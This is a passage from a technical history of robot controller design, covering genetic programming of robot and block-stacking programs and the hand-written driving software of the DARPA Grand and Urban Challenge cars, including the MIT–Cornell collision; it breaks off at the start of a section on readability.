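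When actions run at the same time, Nilsson's argument for reaching the goal no longer applies directly, because it depends on each action, running alone, making a higher condition true. The programmer may not have analysed what happens when the robot moves and rotates at once.

The circuitry also grows for fuzzy programs, as Katz (1998) notes in *A simplifying diagrammatic representation of crisp and fuzzy teleo-reactive semantic circuitry*. If several rules are partly active and each calls another program, the robot needs circuitry for all of those programs at once.

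### Tuning by evolution

Adjusting membership functions by hand is slow because a change to one label can affect every rule that uses it. In the 1990s, several groups used evolutionary search instead. The two-rule controller at the start of this section has four adjustable numbers: the distances at which membership in "near" begins to fall and reaches zero, and the two turning angles. A candidate controller is a list of these numbers, such as (0.5, 1.25, 40, 0).

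The search begins with many random lists. It runs each controller, usually in a simulator, and scores it, perhaps by distance travelled minus a penalty for collisions. It keeps the better lists, combines parts of them, and makes small random changes. For example, the first half of (0.5, 1.25, 40, 0) and the second half of (0.7, 1.6, 30, 0) give (0.5, 1.25, 30, 0). After many rounds, the best controller may perform well without anyone choosing its numbers, though "near" may no longer mean what a reader would expect.

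Researchers soon used the method to evolve more than numbers. Andrea Bonarini and Filippo Basso evolved the context rules that coordinate behaviours, and Edward Tunstel and colleagues evolved the rules themselves for a path-following robot. *Soft computing for autonomous robotic systems*, by Akbarzadeh-T, Kumbla and colleagues, combined fuzzy control both with genetic algorithms, which typically evolve fixed-length lists like those above, and with genetic programming, which can also change a program's size and structure.

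## Genetic programming of robot controllers

Genetic programming evolves whole programs, so the search determines each program's length and structure. John Koza of Stanford University, whose 1992 book set out the method, wanted people to specify only what a program should achieve and let the computer write it.

### How the search works

Koza (2004), in *Introduction to Genetic Programming*, lists five things that a person has to choose before the search starts:

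- the terminals, which are the inputs and basic actions available to a program, such as a sonar reading or "turn left"
- the functions that combine them, such as addition or "if"
- the fitness function, which scores each program
- settings such as the number of programs in the population
- when to stop, and which program to keep

Each program is a tree, with functions at the branching points and terminals at the tips. Koza wrote the trees in LISP, which puts a function and its inputs in brackets, with the function first, so (+ x 1) means x + 1. Because the search assembles trees at random, every part has to work in every position. For example, Koza's division function returns 1 instead of crashing when the divisor is 0.

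The search follows the same cycle as the evolutionary tuning of fuzzy rules, but it works on trees:

1. Create a population of random trees. For each tree, pick a function, fill each of its places with another random function or a terminal, and continue until every branch ends in a terminal.
2. Run every program and score it.
3. Select programs at random, giving those with better scores a better chance.
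4. Build the next generation from the selected programs. Copy some unchanged, "mutate" a few by replacing a random subtree with a new one, and cross most of them in pairs.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a program is good enough or the generations run out.

In one of Koza's examples, with a population of 500, each new generation consists of 450 offspring from crossover, 45 copies and 5 mutants. Selection is partly random, so it may pass over the best program or pick a poor one. This is deliberate, because a poor program can still contain a useful part.

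Crossover reuses such parts. For example, two small robot programs might use *if-close*, which performs its first action when an obstacle is near and its second otherwise, and *do2*, which performs two actions in order. The robot runs its program repeatedly.

```
Parent 1:     (if-close left right)
Parent 2:     (do2 (do2 forward forward) right)
```

The first robot turns on the spot forever. The second drives in a rough circle and hits anything in its way. Crossover picks a random point in each tree and exchanges the subtrees at those points. If it picks "right" in the first parent and "(do2 forward forward)" in the second, the result is:

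```
Offspring 1:  (if-close left (do2 forward forward))
Offspring 2:  (do2 right right)
```

The first offspring drives until something is near and then turns left, which neither parent could do. The second only spins. The search cannot predict which exchanges will help, so it scores both offspring, and selection favors the higher-scoring one.

Koza's smallest complete example evolves a formula, not a robot controller, from a population of four programs. The goal is a formula that equals x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, and the score is the total error, so lower is better. The four random initial programs are x + 1 (error 0.67), x² + 1 (1.00), 2 (1.70) and x (2.67). The search copies the first program, mutates the third, and crosses the first two by replacing one x in x·x + 1 with x + 1. The crossover gives (x + 1)·x + 1, which equals x² + x + 1.

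Success after one generation is unusual, and Koza arranged the example to fit on a page. In a more typical run, the target was x⁴ + x³ + x² + x and the population was 500 programs. The lowest error was 4.47 in the random population and 2.57 in generation 2, and it reached zero in generation 34.

### Koza and Rice's box-pushing robot

Koza and James Rice applied the method to a simulated robot in *Automatic Programming of Robots Using Genetic Programming* (1992). The robot had to find a box in the middle of an irregularly shaped room and push it to a wall. Their main choices were these:

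| Part of the set-up | Choice |
|---|---|
| Terminals | 12 sonar distances; move forward, turn left, turn right |
| Functions | "If bumped", "if stuck", "if one number is no greater than another", "do two things in order" |
| Fitness | Remaining distance between the box and the nearest wall, added up over four starting positions of the robot |
| Search | 500 programs, up to 51 generations |

A program that never moves the box scores 26.5, and one that gets it to a wall from all four starting positions scores 0. In generation 45 the search produced a program that scored 0. It contained 305 functions and terminals.

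By then the search had gone through 46 generations of 500 programs, or 23,000 programs. Running each from four starting positions could take up to 92,000 trials. At a minute per trial, a real robot would need about 64 days of continuous pushing, so the experiment depended on simulation.

The result is impressive partly because the score gave the search so little guidance. A robot that finds the box and stops just short of it scores 26.5, the same as one that never moves. The score did not reward finding the box, getting behind it or pushing it straight, yet the final program must have managed some version of all three.

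Koza and Rice selected programs using the same four starting positions that defined success. A score of 0 therefore shows that the program worked from those four positions in one simulated room. It is no evidence that the program would work from other positions or in a room of another shape, let alone with noisy sonars or real wheels. A program with 305 parts can contain many turns that happen to suit one room, and the score did not penalize them.

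### The case for evolving a controller

Koza's aim is to answer a question he attributes to the machine learning pioneer Arthur Samuel about how computers can do what is needed "without being told exactly how". Koza and Rice needed only a way to run a program and measure where the box ended up. They did not have to supply the goal-reduction rules that GAPPS required or the action descriptions that a planner like STRIPS required.

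Genetic programming has an advantage when the effects of an action are easy to simulate but hard to reason about. For example, when a robot pushes a box off-centre, the box swivels by an amount that depends on the angle and point of contact. A planner would need a rule that predicts the swivel and can be used in reverse to decide where to push. A genetic search can use a simulator directly, although someone has to write the physics into it. Koza and Rice argued that their approach also needed much less human knowledge than earlier reinforcement-learning work on the same task, but other researchers disputed this.

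The other argument for genetic programming is that nobody has to fix the size and shape of the solution in advance. In Koza's polynomial examples, the search determined how many additions and multiplications the answer needed.

Genetic programming can evolve subroutines. One of Koza's example problems is to compute the difference in volume between two boxes from their lengths, widths and heights. A program can contain a separate multiplication for each box and subtract the results, or it can define a "volume" subroutine once and call it twice. In Koza's extended version of genetic programming, each member of the population has a main program and one or more subroutines, which evolve together.

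Koza acknowledged that "nothing is guaranteed". A run can use up its generations without solving the problem, and a second run with different random numbers may produce a different result. The search also optimizes only what the score measures. Koza and Rice's score depended on where the box finished, so it didn't penalize a program for taking a long route or bumping into walls. An engineer who cares about such things has to include them in the fitness function, and will probably discover some of them only after watching an evolved robot behave in an unwanted way.

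### Evolving teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs suit genetic programming because an ordered list of rules is easy to cut up and recombine. The regression property also provides a standard for judging the evolved programs, since Nilsson's argument that a program will reach its goal depends on it.

Srinivasan (2002), in *Development of Block-Stacking Teleo-Reactive Programs using Genetic Programming*, evolved programs that stack lettered or numbered blocks in a set order. The programs had one test, whether a given block is on top of another, and one action, moving a block to another block's column. Evolved programs stacked four blocks correctly in as many as 500 randomly generated cases, and the method also succeeded with five and six blocks.

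Attempts to evolve programs with the regression property mostly failed. This is not very surprising, because many programs can finish a stack by a roundabout route, and their rules need not be ordered by progress towards the goal. Srinivasan also tried rewarding the programs that needed the fewest moves once they could stack the blocks perfectly. This produced one program, which he thought had probably arisen by chance rather than evolution.

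Without the regression property, the evidence that such a program works has to come from testing. The testing was quite strong for four blocks. Four different blocks can form only 73 arrangements if we ignore where each stack stands on the table, so 500 random cases probably include nearly all of them. But five blocks can form 501 arrangements and six can form 4,051, and 500 cases would cover at most an eighth of the arrangements for six. Nilsson's argument would cover any number of blocks.

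A year later, Kochenderfer (2003), in *Evolving Hierarchical and Recursive Teleo-Reactive Programs through Genetic Programming*, looked for programs that would work for a stack of any height. Such a program needs some form of repetition, so he let each main program have up to three subprograms, and all of them could call one another. Because randomly assembled programs of this kind can easily call themselves forever, he set a limit on call depth that varied with the number of blocks.

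Kochenderfer's search used a population of 60,000 and took "a few days" on a 900 MHz Sun workstation. It found two solutions that he describes as completely general. This result is much stronger than Koza and Rice's, because a general program cannot depend on the particular cases used to select it.

Genetic programming took a lot of computation to find these programs. Langley and Choi's system later learned recursive rules from single worked solutions, although it needed descriptions of its basic skills, which a genetic search does not need. Nilsson had also written a block-stacking program by hand, so people already knew that compact solutions existed and roughly which facts they had to test. The genetic programming experiments measured finished stacks, so they provide little evidence of how well the evolved programs recover from disturbances, which was the main attraction of teleo-reactive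 programs.

### Koza's indifference to correctness and parsimony

Today's advocates of programmatic policies usually prefer programs because people can read and check them, but Koza had other reasons. Early in his 1992 book, he lists seven principles that computer scientists normally expect a method to follow: correctness, consistency, justifiability, certainty, orderliness, parsimony and decisiveness. He argues that genetic programming follows none of them, and that people trained in a field built on logic find this hard to accept.

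Almost every program in a genetic programming population is wrong, and the search makes progress by mixing these wrong programs. It keeps contradictory approaches in the population, relies on chance at each step, and produces a final program with no derivation to justify it. It also doesn't favor a short program over a long one with the same score.

The polynomial run shows the effect on parsimony. Its final formula was exactly right, but it had cos(x − x) − (x − x) in place of 1, which Koza remarks no human programmer would have written. The clutter is harmless here because anyone who knows some algebra can remove it. With a 305-part robot program, the reader has to work out which parts matter in which situations, and some parts may be introns, which have no effect.

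Koza chose programs because they are flexible. They can contain conditions, subroutines, loops and memory, and they can grow as the problem requires. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses a language model to propose the program and a separate numerical search to set its constants. By comparison, it emphasizes that all its policies have fewer than 35 lines and that people can read, edit and debug them. All but the policy for a four-legged robot also have fewer than ten adjustable numbers.

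Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different properties. A search can modify programs flexibly whether or not people can follow them. Programs are readable when they are short and their parts have familiar meanings. Koza's basic method did nothing to ensure either, so the controllers it evolved were not necessarily readable just because they were programs. An engineer can add a length penalty to the fitness function, but the search may then discard a long program that would have led to a good solution.

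Some later users of the method did make readability a goal. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) evolved controllers in the form of short equations, using data recorded from the system to be controlled. It compared this with the more obvious approach of training a neural network and then evolving an equation that imitates the network's outputs.

### Genetic programming since 2025

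Researchers still evolve controllers, but many now restrict the search to formats that people find easy to read. *BASIL* (2025) evolves short lists of rules. One of its tests was Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that must swing its free end up to a certain height. The standard version deducts a point for each time step, so scores closer to zero are better. A policy with three rules and seven conditions averaged −75.1, against −94.2 for a neural network. This is a good score for such a small program, although Acrobot is a simple task and the comparison involves only one type of neural controller.

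In *Learning Task Execution Hierarchies for Redundant Robots*, Adami, Synodinos and colleagues (2025) ran an evolved controller on a real robot, a wheeled ABB machine with two seven-joint arms. An arm with this many joints can usually reach a point in many ways, so it can perform other tasks at the same time, such as staying away from its joint limits. Engineers normally rank these tasks by hand. In this system, each member of the population is a ranked list of tasks, with a numerical setting and an on/off switch for each task.

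A task lower in the list can use only the movements that leave the higher ones undisturbed. If q̇₁ and q̇₂ are the joint speeds that two tasks call for, the robot moves at

q̇ = q̇₁ + (I − J₁†J₁) q̇₂.

J₁ is a matrix that relates joint speeds to the first task, J₁† is its pseudoinverse (the nearest thing it has to an inverse), and I is the identity matrix. The bracket removes the part of q̇₂ that would interfere with the first task. Suppose an arm has two sliding joints in a row, so the gripper's speed is the sum of theirs. The first task is to keep the gripper still, and the second is to slide the first joint forward at 10 centimetres per second. The formula changes the command for the second task from (10, 0) to (5, −5). The first joint then moves forward at half the requested speed, and the second moves back at the same speed to keep the gripper still.

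The user sets the weights of precision, safety, freedom of movement and time in each list's score. The researchers added four useless tasks to the four useful ones to test whether the search could cope with distractions. They evolved the list in simulation and ran it on the robot without further tuning. They report that it adapted to moving obstacles and changing targets. Only the wheeled base had distance sensors, so the arms could not avoid obstacles in this way.

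This kind of program is simple by Koza's standards, with no conditions or subroutines. People wrote all the tasks and the formula that combines them, and the search chose the tasks' order, settings and switches. That probably helps explain why the controller transferred so easily, since much of it was standard robotics before evolution began.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was for Kochenderfer. *Enabling Population-Level Parallelism in Tree-Based Genetic Programming for GPU Acceleration* (2025) describes software that evaluates many trees at once on a graphics processor. It runs up to 304 times as fast as earlier graphics-processor versions and connects directly to several robot simulators. But faster evaluation does not improve the random changes that produce new programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes traditional genetic programming as prone to combinatorial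 explosion and replaces the random changes with new variants written by a language model.

Other researchers keep the random changes but give the search a better starting point. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino et al., 2026) describes an assistant for writing behavior trees. In these trees, some nodes run their branches in order until one fails, others try them in order until one succeeds, and the leaves test conditions or perform actions. The user states a goal, and a planner drafts a tree with help from a language model. Genetic programming can then search for improvements in the background while the user edits the tree by hand.

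Several restrictions keep the evolved trees tidy. For example, the search may not put two identical leaves next to each other, and the user can lock any node that the search should not change. Styrud and colleagues want programs to be "transparent and readable". They count genetic programming among learning methods, whose main drawback, in their view, is that the learned solutions are hard to verify, edit and debug.

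In a test of the assistant, 60 people had 15 minutes for each task with a simulated mobile robot arm, such as stacking cubes or setting a table. People with the full assistant did better than people without it and better than the assistant alone. A good solution had only about 15 nodes, and the tasks contained no random events, because early tests suggested that users could not build trees to handle them in the time available.

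## Hand-written driving software in the DARPA Grand and Urban Challenges

In the 2000s, engineers tried to make full-sized cars drive themselves across a desert and later through traffic, whereas the programs that Koza and others evolved had pushed a box around a room or stacked a few blocks. The leading teams wrote most of the code for driving decisions by hand. They divided the task into modules, wrote each one separately, and tested the whole car until it rarely failed. Unlike Brooks and Nilsson, they didn't argue for one kind of program, and a single car might use finite-state machines, search algorithms, formulas from control engineering and statistical filters.

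### The three races

Congress wanted a third of US military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) explain in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that existing research programmes seemed unlikely to meet that goal, so DARPA announced a race.

| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004, Mojave Desert | 229 km | 15 | 0 | Sandstorm (Carnegie Mellon), about 12 km |
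| October 2005, Mojave Desert | 212 km | 23 | 5 | Stanley (Stanford), 6 h 54 min |
| November 2007, former air base in California | 85 km | 11 | 6 | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), 4 h 10 min |

Two hours before the start of each desert race, DARPA gave every team a list of GPS points, with the permitted corridor width and speed limit for each stretch. The robots did not have to choose a route or deal with traffic. When a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so that the other could pass it as a stationary obstacle.

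The 2007 Urban Challenge required the cars to obey California's traffic rules while driving among ten other robots and about 50 human-driven cars. Three of the six finishers needed no human intervention.

In 2004 the best robot covered only 7.3 miles, according to Thrun's *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*. That robot, Sandstorm, left the road on a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment. Wikipedia's *Stanley (vehicle)* attributes many of the other failures to software that misread shadows. If so, the robots' main weakness was perception. Stanford's team put much of its effort for 2005 into improving it.

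### Stanley's pipeline

DARPA had told the competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could physically complete the course. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) say they therefore decided to "treat autonomous navigation as a software problem".

Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, ran about 30 modules in parallel, divided into six groups: sensor interfaces, perception, control, the vehicle interface, the user interface, and shared services such as data logging. No master program coordinated them. Each module ran at its own pace and published its results for others to use, and all data was time-stamped. A health monitor restarted any module that crashed.

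Data flowed in one direction, from sensors to motors. Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and a mapping module used the readings to label each patch as drivable, occupied or unknown. Ten times a second, the path planner generated many possible paths, which differed in how far they moved the car sideways and how quickly. It discarded paths the car could not physically follow and penalized the others for hitting obstacles, leaving the corridor or straying from the centre of the road. It then chose the path with the lowest total penalty.

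The software penalizes leaving the centre of the road because rocks, bushes and fence posts in the desert are mostly at the side. A car that stays in the middle avoids most of them without having to detect them.

The steering module turned the chosen path into an angle for the front wheels. Its basic formula was

δ = ψ + arctan(kx/u),

where ψ is the angle between the car's heading and the path, x is the distance of the front wheels from the path, u is the speed, and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 per second and the car is parallel to the path but one metre to the side. At 10 metres per second, the formula turns the wheels 5.7° towards the path, and at 5 metres per second it turns them 11.3°. In a simplified model of the car, a small error shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), so one metre becomes 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three. The team added corrections for delays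 and tyre slip, which the simplified model leaves out.

Three modules recommended a speed, and Stanley always used the lowest. For example, if the path planner recommended 50 km/h, the module that monitored bumps and slopes recommended 35, and the health monitor recommended 16 because the GPS signal was lost, Stanley drove at 16. A fuzzy controller that weighted the three equally would have driven at about 34 km/h, roughly twice the health monitor's recommended speed.

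### What Stanley learned

People designed this structure, but learning algorithms set some of the most important numbers in it. The mapping module is the clearest example. In its simplest form, it marked an obstacle wherever two nearby laser points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. The lasers reached up to 30 metres ahead, and at that distance an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt shifts a point's measured height by about 26 centimetres. The simple rule could therefore mark flat road as an obstacle, and in the team's test data it wrongly marked 12.6% of the drivable ground.

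The height errors grew with the time between the two measurements, so the team replaced the fixed rule with a statistical one that required stronger evidence when the measurements were further apart in time. To set the rule's thresholds, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software labelled the ground under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. It then adjusted one threshold at a time, keeping each change that made the rule's output match these labels more closely.

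On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles barely changed, going from 22.6% to 22.0%. The side-strip figures were low because much of the ground beside the road was also flat.

Stanley also learned during the race. Its lasers could detect obstacles reliably only to about 22 metres, which was enough to drive at 40 km/h. A camera could see further, but the colour of a desert road changes with the surface and the light. The software learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had found to be drivable, then looked for the same colours further away. When Stanley moved from pavement to grass, the software adapted in less than a second.

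The team used the camera to control Stanley's speed but not its steering, because grass ahead could be drivable without matching the road's colour. If the camera found no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed down. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes, possibly behind Sandstorm.

A third learning procedure used a human driver's speeds on rough ground to set the largest jolt Stanley would tolerate and how quickly it sped up afterwards. In all these cases, people decided what the parameters controlled and used data to set their values. The term "hand-written" is therefore fair for Stanley's decisions but misleading for its perception.

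### How much testing was enough?

The Stanford team measured progress by the average distance between failures serious enough for a human driver to intervene. This distance rose from about 1.6 kilometres in December 2004 to 32 kilometres in July 2005. Stanley drove the last 670 kilometres before the qualifying event without such a failure, including about 320 kilometres in a single run. By then it had driven more than 1,900 kilometres by itself.

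This was a large improvement, but it left considerable doubt about whether Stanley could finish a 212-kilometre race. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, a car that averages one every 224 kilometres has a 5% chance of driving 670 kilometres without any. Such a car would have only about a 39% chance of finishing the race. The tests could not rule out odds that low, even if the race had been no harder than the test courses.

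In the race, Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each time, nearly always on one stretch. The delays gave the data the wrong time stamps, which put nonexistent obstacles on the map. Stanley swerved noticeably four times and once drove onto the bank beside the road, but the bank happened to be drivable.

### Boss's three layers

Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe, had to choose routes and deal with other drivers as well as avoid obstacles. Its planning software had three layers:

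- The mission layer compared possible routes to the next checkpoint. It took account of speed limits, blocked roads and slow manoeuvres, so a longer route could beat a faster one that required a U-turn.
- The behaviour layer contained the traffic rules. It decided when to change lanes, whose turn it was at a junction, and what to do when something went wrong.
- The motion layer received a goal from the behaviour layer, such as a point further along the lane. It generated possible paths to points near the centre of the lane, scored them for obstacles, smoothness and distance from the centre, and drove along the best one.

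This resembles the three-layer designs that Gat described, with a slow planner at the top and fast control at the bottom. The motion layer needed no information about why it had to reach a point. If it could not find a path, it reported failure, and the behaviour layer chose another goal.

### A decision at a four-way stop

At a junction where every road has a stop sign, drivers go in the order in which they arrive. A person needs little more instruction than that, but Urmson and colleagues had to define "arrive" in terms of Boss's sensor data, in which cars could briefly disappear or split into several objects.

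They solved this by tracking places instead of cars. The software drew a small area behind each stop line, extending 3 metres back along the lane with a margin of 1 metre on all sides. The decision then worked as follows:

1. An area becomes occupied when the estimated front bumper of any vehicle, including Boss, enters it. The software records the time.
2. If the bumper disappears from the data, the area stays occupied for a short while, so that a car does not lose its turn because of a brief sensor error.
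3. The software subtracts about half a second from the arrival time of a car on Boss's right and adds about half a second for one on its left. This makes Boss give way to the right when two cars arrive almost together.
4. It sorts the occupied areas by adjusted arrival time. Boss has priority when its own area is first.

Suppose a car on the left arrives at 9.8 seconds, Boss at 10.0 and a car on the right at 10.3. The adjusted times are 10.3 for the left, 10.0 for Boss and 9.8 for the right. The car on the right goes first although it arrived last, and Boss goes second.

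Having priority isn't enough if something blocks the way out of the junction. Boss then waited 15 seconds for the obstruction to clear. If it remained, the software gave that route a high cost and asked the mission layer for another. If no other route existed, Boss treated the other vehicle as broken down and looked for a way around it. In the notation of the earlier schools, a simplified version would be:

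```
another area is ahead of Boss's in the order → wait
the way through the junction is clear        → drive through
the way has been blocked for under 15 s      → wait
another route exists                         → take it
T                                            → find a way around
```

Junior, Stanford's car for the 2007 race, had a rule for handling cars that stayed at a stop line when it was their turn to go. It waited until the stop-line zones that were occupied when it arrived had cleared or a time limit had expired (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, *Junior*, 2008). It also had a separate state, STOP_FOR_CHEATERS, for cars that went out of turn.

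To decide whether it could cross moving traffic, Boss added the time needed to cross, the delay in its own system and a safety gap between vehicles. If these were 4, 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, it needed 7 seconds. A car 90 metres away at 12 metres per second would arrive in 7.5 seconds. Boss also required the gap to remain large enough for a full second before it moved. In this example, the gap would be too short after half a second, so Boss would wait. The one-second rule was meant to guard against cars that briefly vanished from the data, but it also made Boss slightly more cautious.

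### What the cars did when they got stuck

Boss's team wanted a recovery system that would not repeat a failed manoeuvre forever, as Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs could. The software kept a "recovery level" and made bolder attempts as the level rose. After a success, it reset the level to zero but remembered the old value. After a failure, it set the level to one more than the current or remembered value, whichever was higher.

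Suppose Boss cannot get past an obstacle. The level rises to 1, and a small manoeuvre succeeds. If Boss returns to its original goal and gets stuck again, the level rises to 2 and Boss tries something different. If Boss did not remember the level, it could repeat the same failure and the same small manoeuvre indefinitely.

On an ordinary road, the stages were:

1. Try to reach a point 20 metres ahead, then 30, then 40.
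2. Back up 10 metres to get another view of the obstacle.
3. Try the forward points again, slightly altered.
4. Make a U-turn if there is a lane in the other direction. If there isn't, choose points further and further ahead and drop the requirement to stay near the lane.

The system also declared a failure if Boss didn't make 10 metres of progress in 90 seconds. Junctions and parking lots had their own sequences. A separate rule ran alongside all of them. If the car had moved less than a metre in five minutes, it drove to a randomly chosen point nearby and started again.

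Junior organized similar responses as a finite-state machine with 13 states. In normal driving, it switched between states such as following the road, waiting at a stop sign, crossing a junction and parking. Caltech's car Alice also used a finite-state machine to select traffic rules, as Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe in *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving in an Urban Environment*.

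A "stuckness detector" moved Junior into exceptional states when the car had waited too long or kept returning to the same place. Junior could then cross the centre line to pass an obstruction, or turn around. If these failed, it could use its general-purpose planner, normally reserved for parking lots and U-turns, to reach any nearby point on the road. In the most extreme state, Junior stopped obeying traffic rules and could leave a junction by the wrong exit, because the designers preferred a rule violation to a permanently stuck car.

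The race was only a limited test of these rules. Junior used one to pass a disabled robot, and it tried two on a dirt road where the robot ahead had stopped, but could not find enough space with either. DARPA also paused Junior for a total of 1 hour 18 minutes, partly because other vehicles were stuck. Montemerlo and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear whether any of the robots would have behaved sensibly in a lasting traffic jam.

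### A large team and a small one

Team sizes and test distances give some idea of the effort, though neither Stanford paper gives the number of lines of code. The paper on Boss has 42 authors from Carnegie Mellon, General Motors, Caterpillar, Continental and Intel. Over 16 months, Boss drove more than 3,000 kilometres by itself, half of them in the first three weeks of October 2007.

The team kept a "playbook" of more than 250 driving events, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction. After software changes, it reran a standard set of these to check whether improving one module had broken something else. In endurance runs, the team found other problems, including a 2-millimetre gash in a signal wire that sometimes cut all electrical power to the car.

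A team of 12 core members and 9 part-time contributors built Cornell University's Skynet on the same model of car. Like Boss, it had three planning layers and a recovery system that escalated by stages, and it finished the race. A small team could therefore write a working urban driver by hand. Boss finished faster and had no collision, but it had different sensors and more testing, so the result doesn't show how much its larger team contributed.

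### Failures in the 2007 race

Many of Boss's mistakes came from a fault in one module that the recovery system eventually overcame. Boss once stopped behind a car at a junction and stayed there after the car drove off. To save time, the planner first checked whether anything occupied its goal, but a bug made this check use the car's old position. Every new attempt failed for the same reason until the recovery system chose a U-turn, and the detour added 2.7 kilometres.

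The recovery system was valuable here because it worked without diagnosing the problem, and it would have responded in the same way to a real obstruction. But it was slow. Urmson and colleagues estimate that a human helper could have saved Boss about 15 minutes by intervening three times.

Junior's worst mistake came from a change to a single threshold. In the qualifying event, it had waited too long to join traffic, so the team reduced the distance it required. During the race, Junior turned left from a stop sign in front of a robot approaching at about 32 km/h, and the other robot's supervisors had to pause it. Junior had detected the robot correctly, but the new threshold was too low for faster traffic.

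### The MIT–Cornell collision

About four and a half hours into the race, Skynet collided at low speed with Talos, the car from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both cars had recorded their sensor data and decisions. Members of both teams used these logs to reconstruct the accident in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008).

Skynet arrived at the junction first and had to make a sharp turn beside concrete barriers. Its software had drawn the lane's edges as straight lines between map points, which cut off part of the curve. The barriers took up much of the remaining space. Small changes in the laser readings then made the turn appear impossible, so Skynet kept braking.

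A sensor-processing error then produced a false obstacle. It lasted about two seconds, but it triggered Skynet's recovery system, which made the car reverse towards the stop line. Skynet moved forward again, ignoring small obstacles as its recovery rules prescribed, but soon it again found no way to make the turn. The recovery system then disregarded the lane boundaries, but the barriers still appeared to block the way. The programmers had forbidden a second reversal to prevent an endless loop, so Skynet stood in the junction and waited for the problem to clear.

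Talos was behind Skynet and the human-driven car that DARPA had assigned to follow Skynet. A bug in Talos's map made the lane 3 metres too wide on the left, so its software found room to drive past the human-driven car when it should have queued. At the stop line, Talos detected no moving traffic, so it set off around Skynet.

Talos then had to turn right to line up with the road beyond. At about the same time, a slight change in the sensor data made Skynet's turn appear possible, and Skynet began to move at about 1.5 metres per second. Its software ignored Talos, which was outside Skynet's lane and not in its planned path. Talos's software detected that its path was blocked 0.55 seconds before the impact, which was too late to stop. The cars suffered no more than scrapes, and both finished the race.

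Apart from the bug in Talos's map, the rules involved had sensible purposes:

| Rule | Purpose | Effect in the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet plans only inside its lane boundaries | Keep the car in its lane | The turn appeared impossible, so the car stopped repeatedly |
| Skynet may not reverse a second time | Prevent an endless loop | The car waited in the middle of the junction |
| Talos treats anything slower than 3 m/s as stationary | Avoid false alarms, since fixed objects can appear to move as the car passes them | Talos did not predict that Skynet would move forward |
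| Talos keeps no special distance from objects inside a junction | Such objects are usually signs, traffic islands or trees | Talos could plan a path close to Skynet |

The accident would not have happened without most of these factors occurring together. Talos would have passed Skynet safely if Skynet had stayed still, and would have classified it as moving and given way if it had moved faster than 3 metres per second. It had done so half an hour earlier, when it braked and swerved to avoid Virginia Tech's faster-moving car, Odin.

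The accident was only partly a coincidence, however. Talos had already collided with a slow-moving car called Caroline, which its software had also classified as a stationary object. (Urmson and colleagues count only one collision in the race, but Fletcher and colleagues found two in the logs and race footage.) The threshold of 3 metres per second reduced false alarms, but it predictably caused the software to misclassify vehicles moving more slowly than that, as other robots sometimes did.

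Each team could have tested its own car against every rule in the table without finding this combination. Skynet's pauses were harmless on an empty road, and Talos's treatment of slow objects worked well with barriers and parked cars. The danger appeared when Skynet's recovery procedure produced the kind of movement that Talos's perception ignored.

### The teams' own lessons

Fletcher and colleagues identify three broader faults: the cars could not reliably track slow vehicles, they did not anticipate what other vehicles would do, and their planners gave too much weight to lanes and too little to nearby vehicles. They propose better vehicle detection, communication between cars, and planners that rank their constraints. A human driver would normally cross a lane marking to stay clear of another car. Earlier in the race, one of the DARPA drivers even drove onto the kerb to leave room for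 Skynet, although there was enough space on the road.

Boss's team drew a similar conclusion about perception. Its software classified an object as a vehicle only if the object was in a lane or parking lot and had recently moved. Boss would therefore wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. Adding traffic rules could not fix this because the program had no information to distinguish the two.

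Urmson and colleagues knew of no formal method that could prove a car would behave correctly in the real world, although engineers could prove properties of individual parts such as a planning algorithm. The playbook had worked "relatively well" for the race, but a team could easily write software that passed its 250 tests and failed elsewhere. To reduce this risk, Urmson's team let human drivers interact with Boss in unscripted ways, but they expected commercial cars to need a better approach.

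They also regretted some of the recovery system's complexity and suggested that future cars ask a person for help. The Stanford team listed more missing abilities. Junior could not handle traffic lights, and nobody had tested it with cyclists or pedestrians.

### Driving software in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since moved many of these decisions into neural networks. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, a single network trained on video replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. The network outputs driving commands, so programmers don't write a rule for each kind of junction.

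Other companies combine a learned driver with separate checks. In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a system in which a large neural network interprets the scene and generates possible paths, and a separate validation layer in the car checks them. In January 2026 Nvidia presented software for Mercedes-Benz cars that runs a learned driver beside a conventional one that is easier to trace. A safety evaluator switches to the conventional driver when confidence in the learned one is too low.

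These newer combined systems learn the manoeuvres and use other software to limit them, which is almost the reverse of Stanley, whose programmers wrote the decisions and used learning to set thresholds. The limits still depend on perception. A rule that kept Talos two metres from every vehicle would not have prevented its collision with Skynet, because Talos's software had not identified Skynet as a vehicle.

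## Whether people could read, predict and debug these programs

The early schools hardly ever tested readability in the most direct way, by giving people a program and asking what the robot would do. Most of the evidence on their claims comes from the programs themselves, remarks by the people who wrote them, and a few experiments run much later.

### Evolved programs and their unused parts

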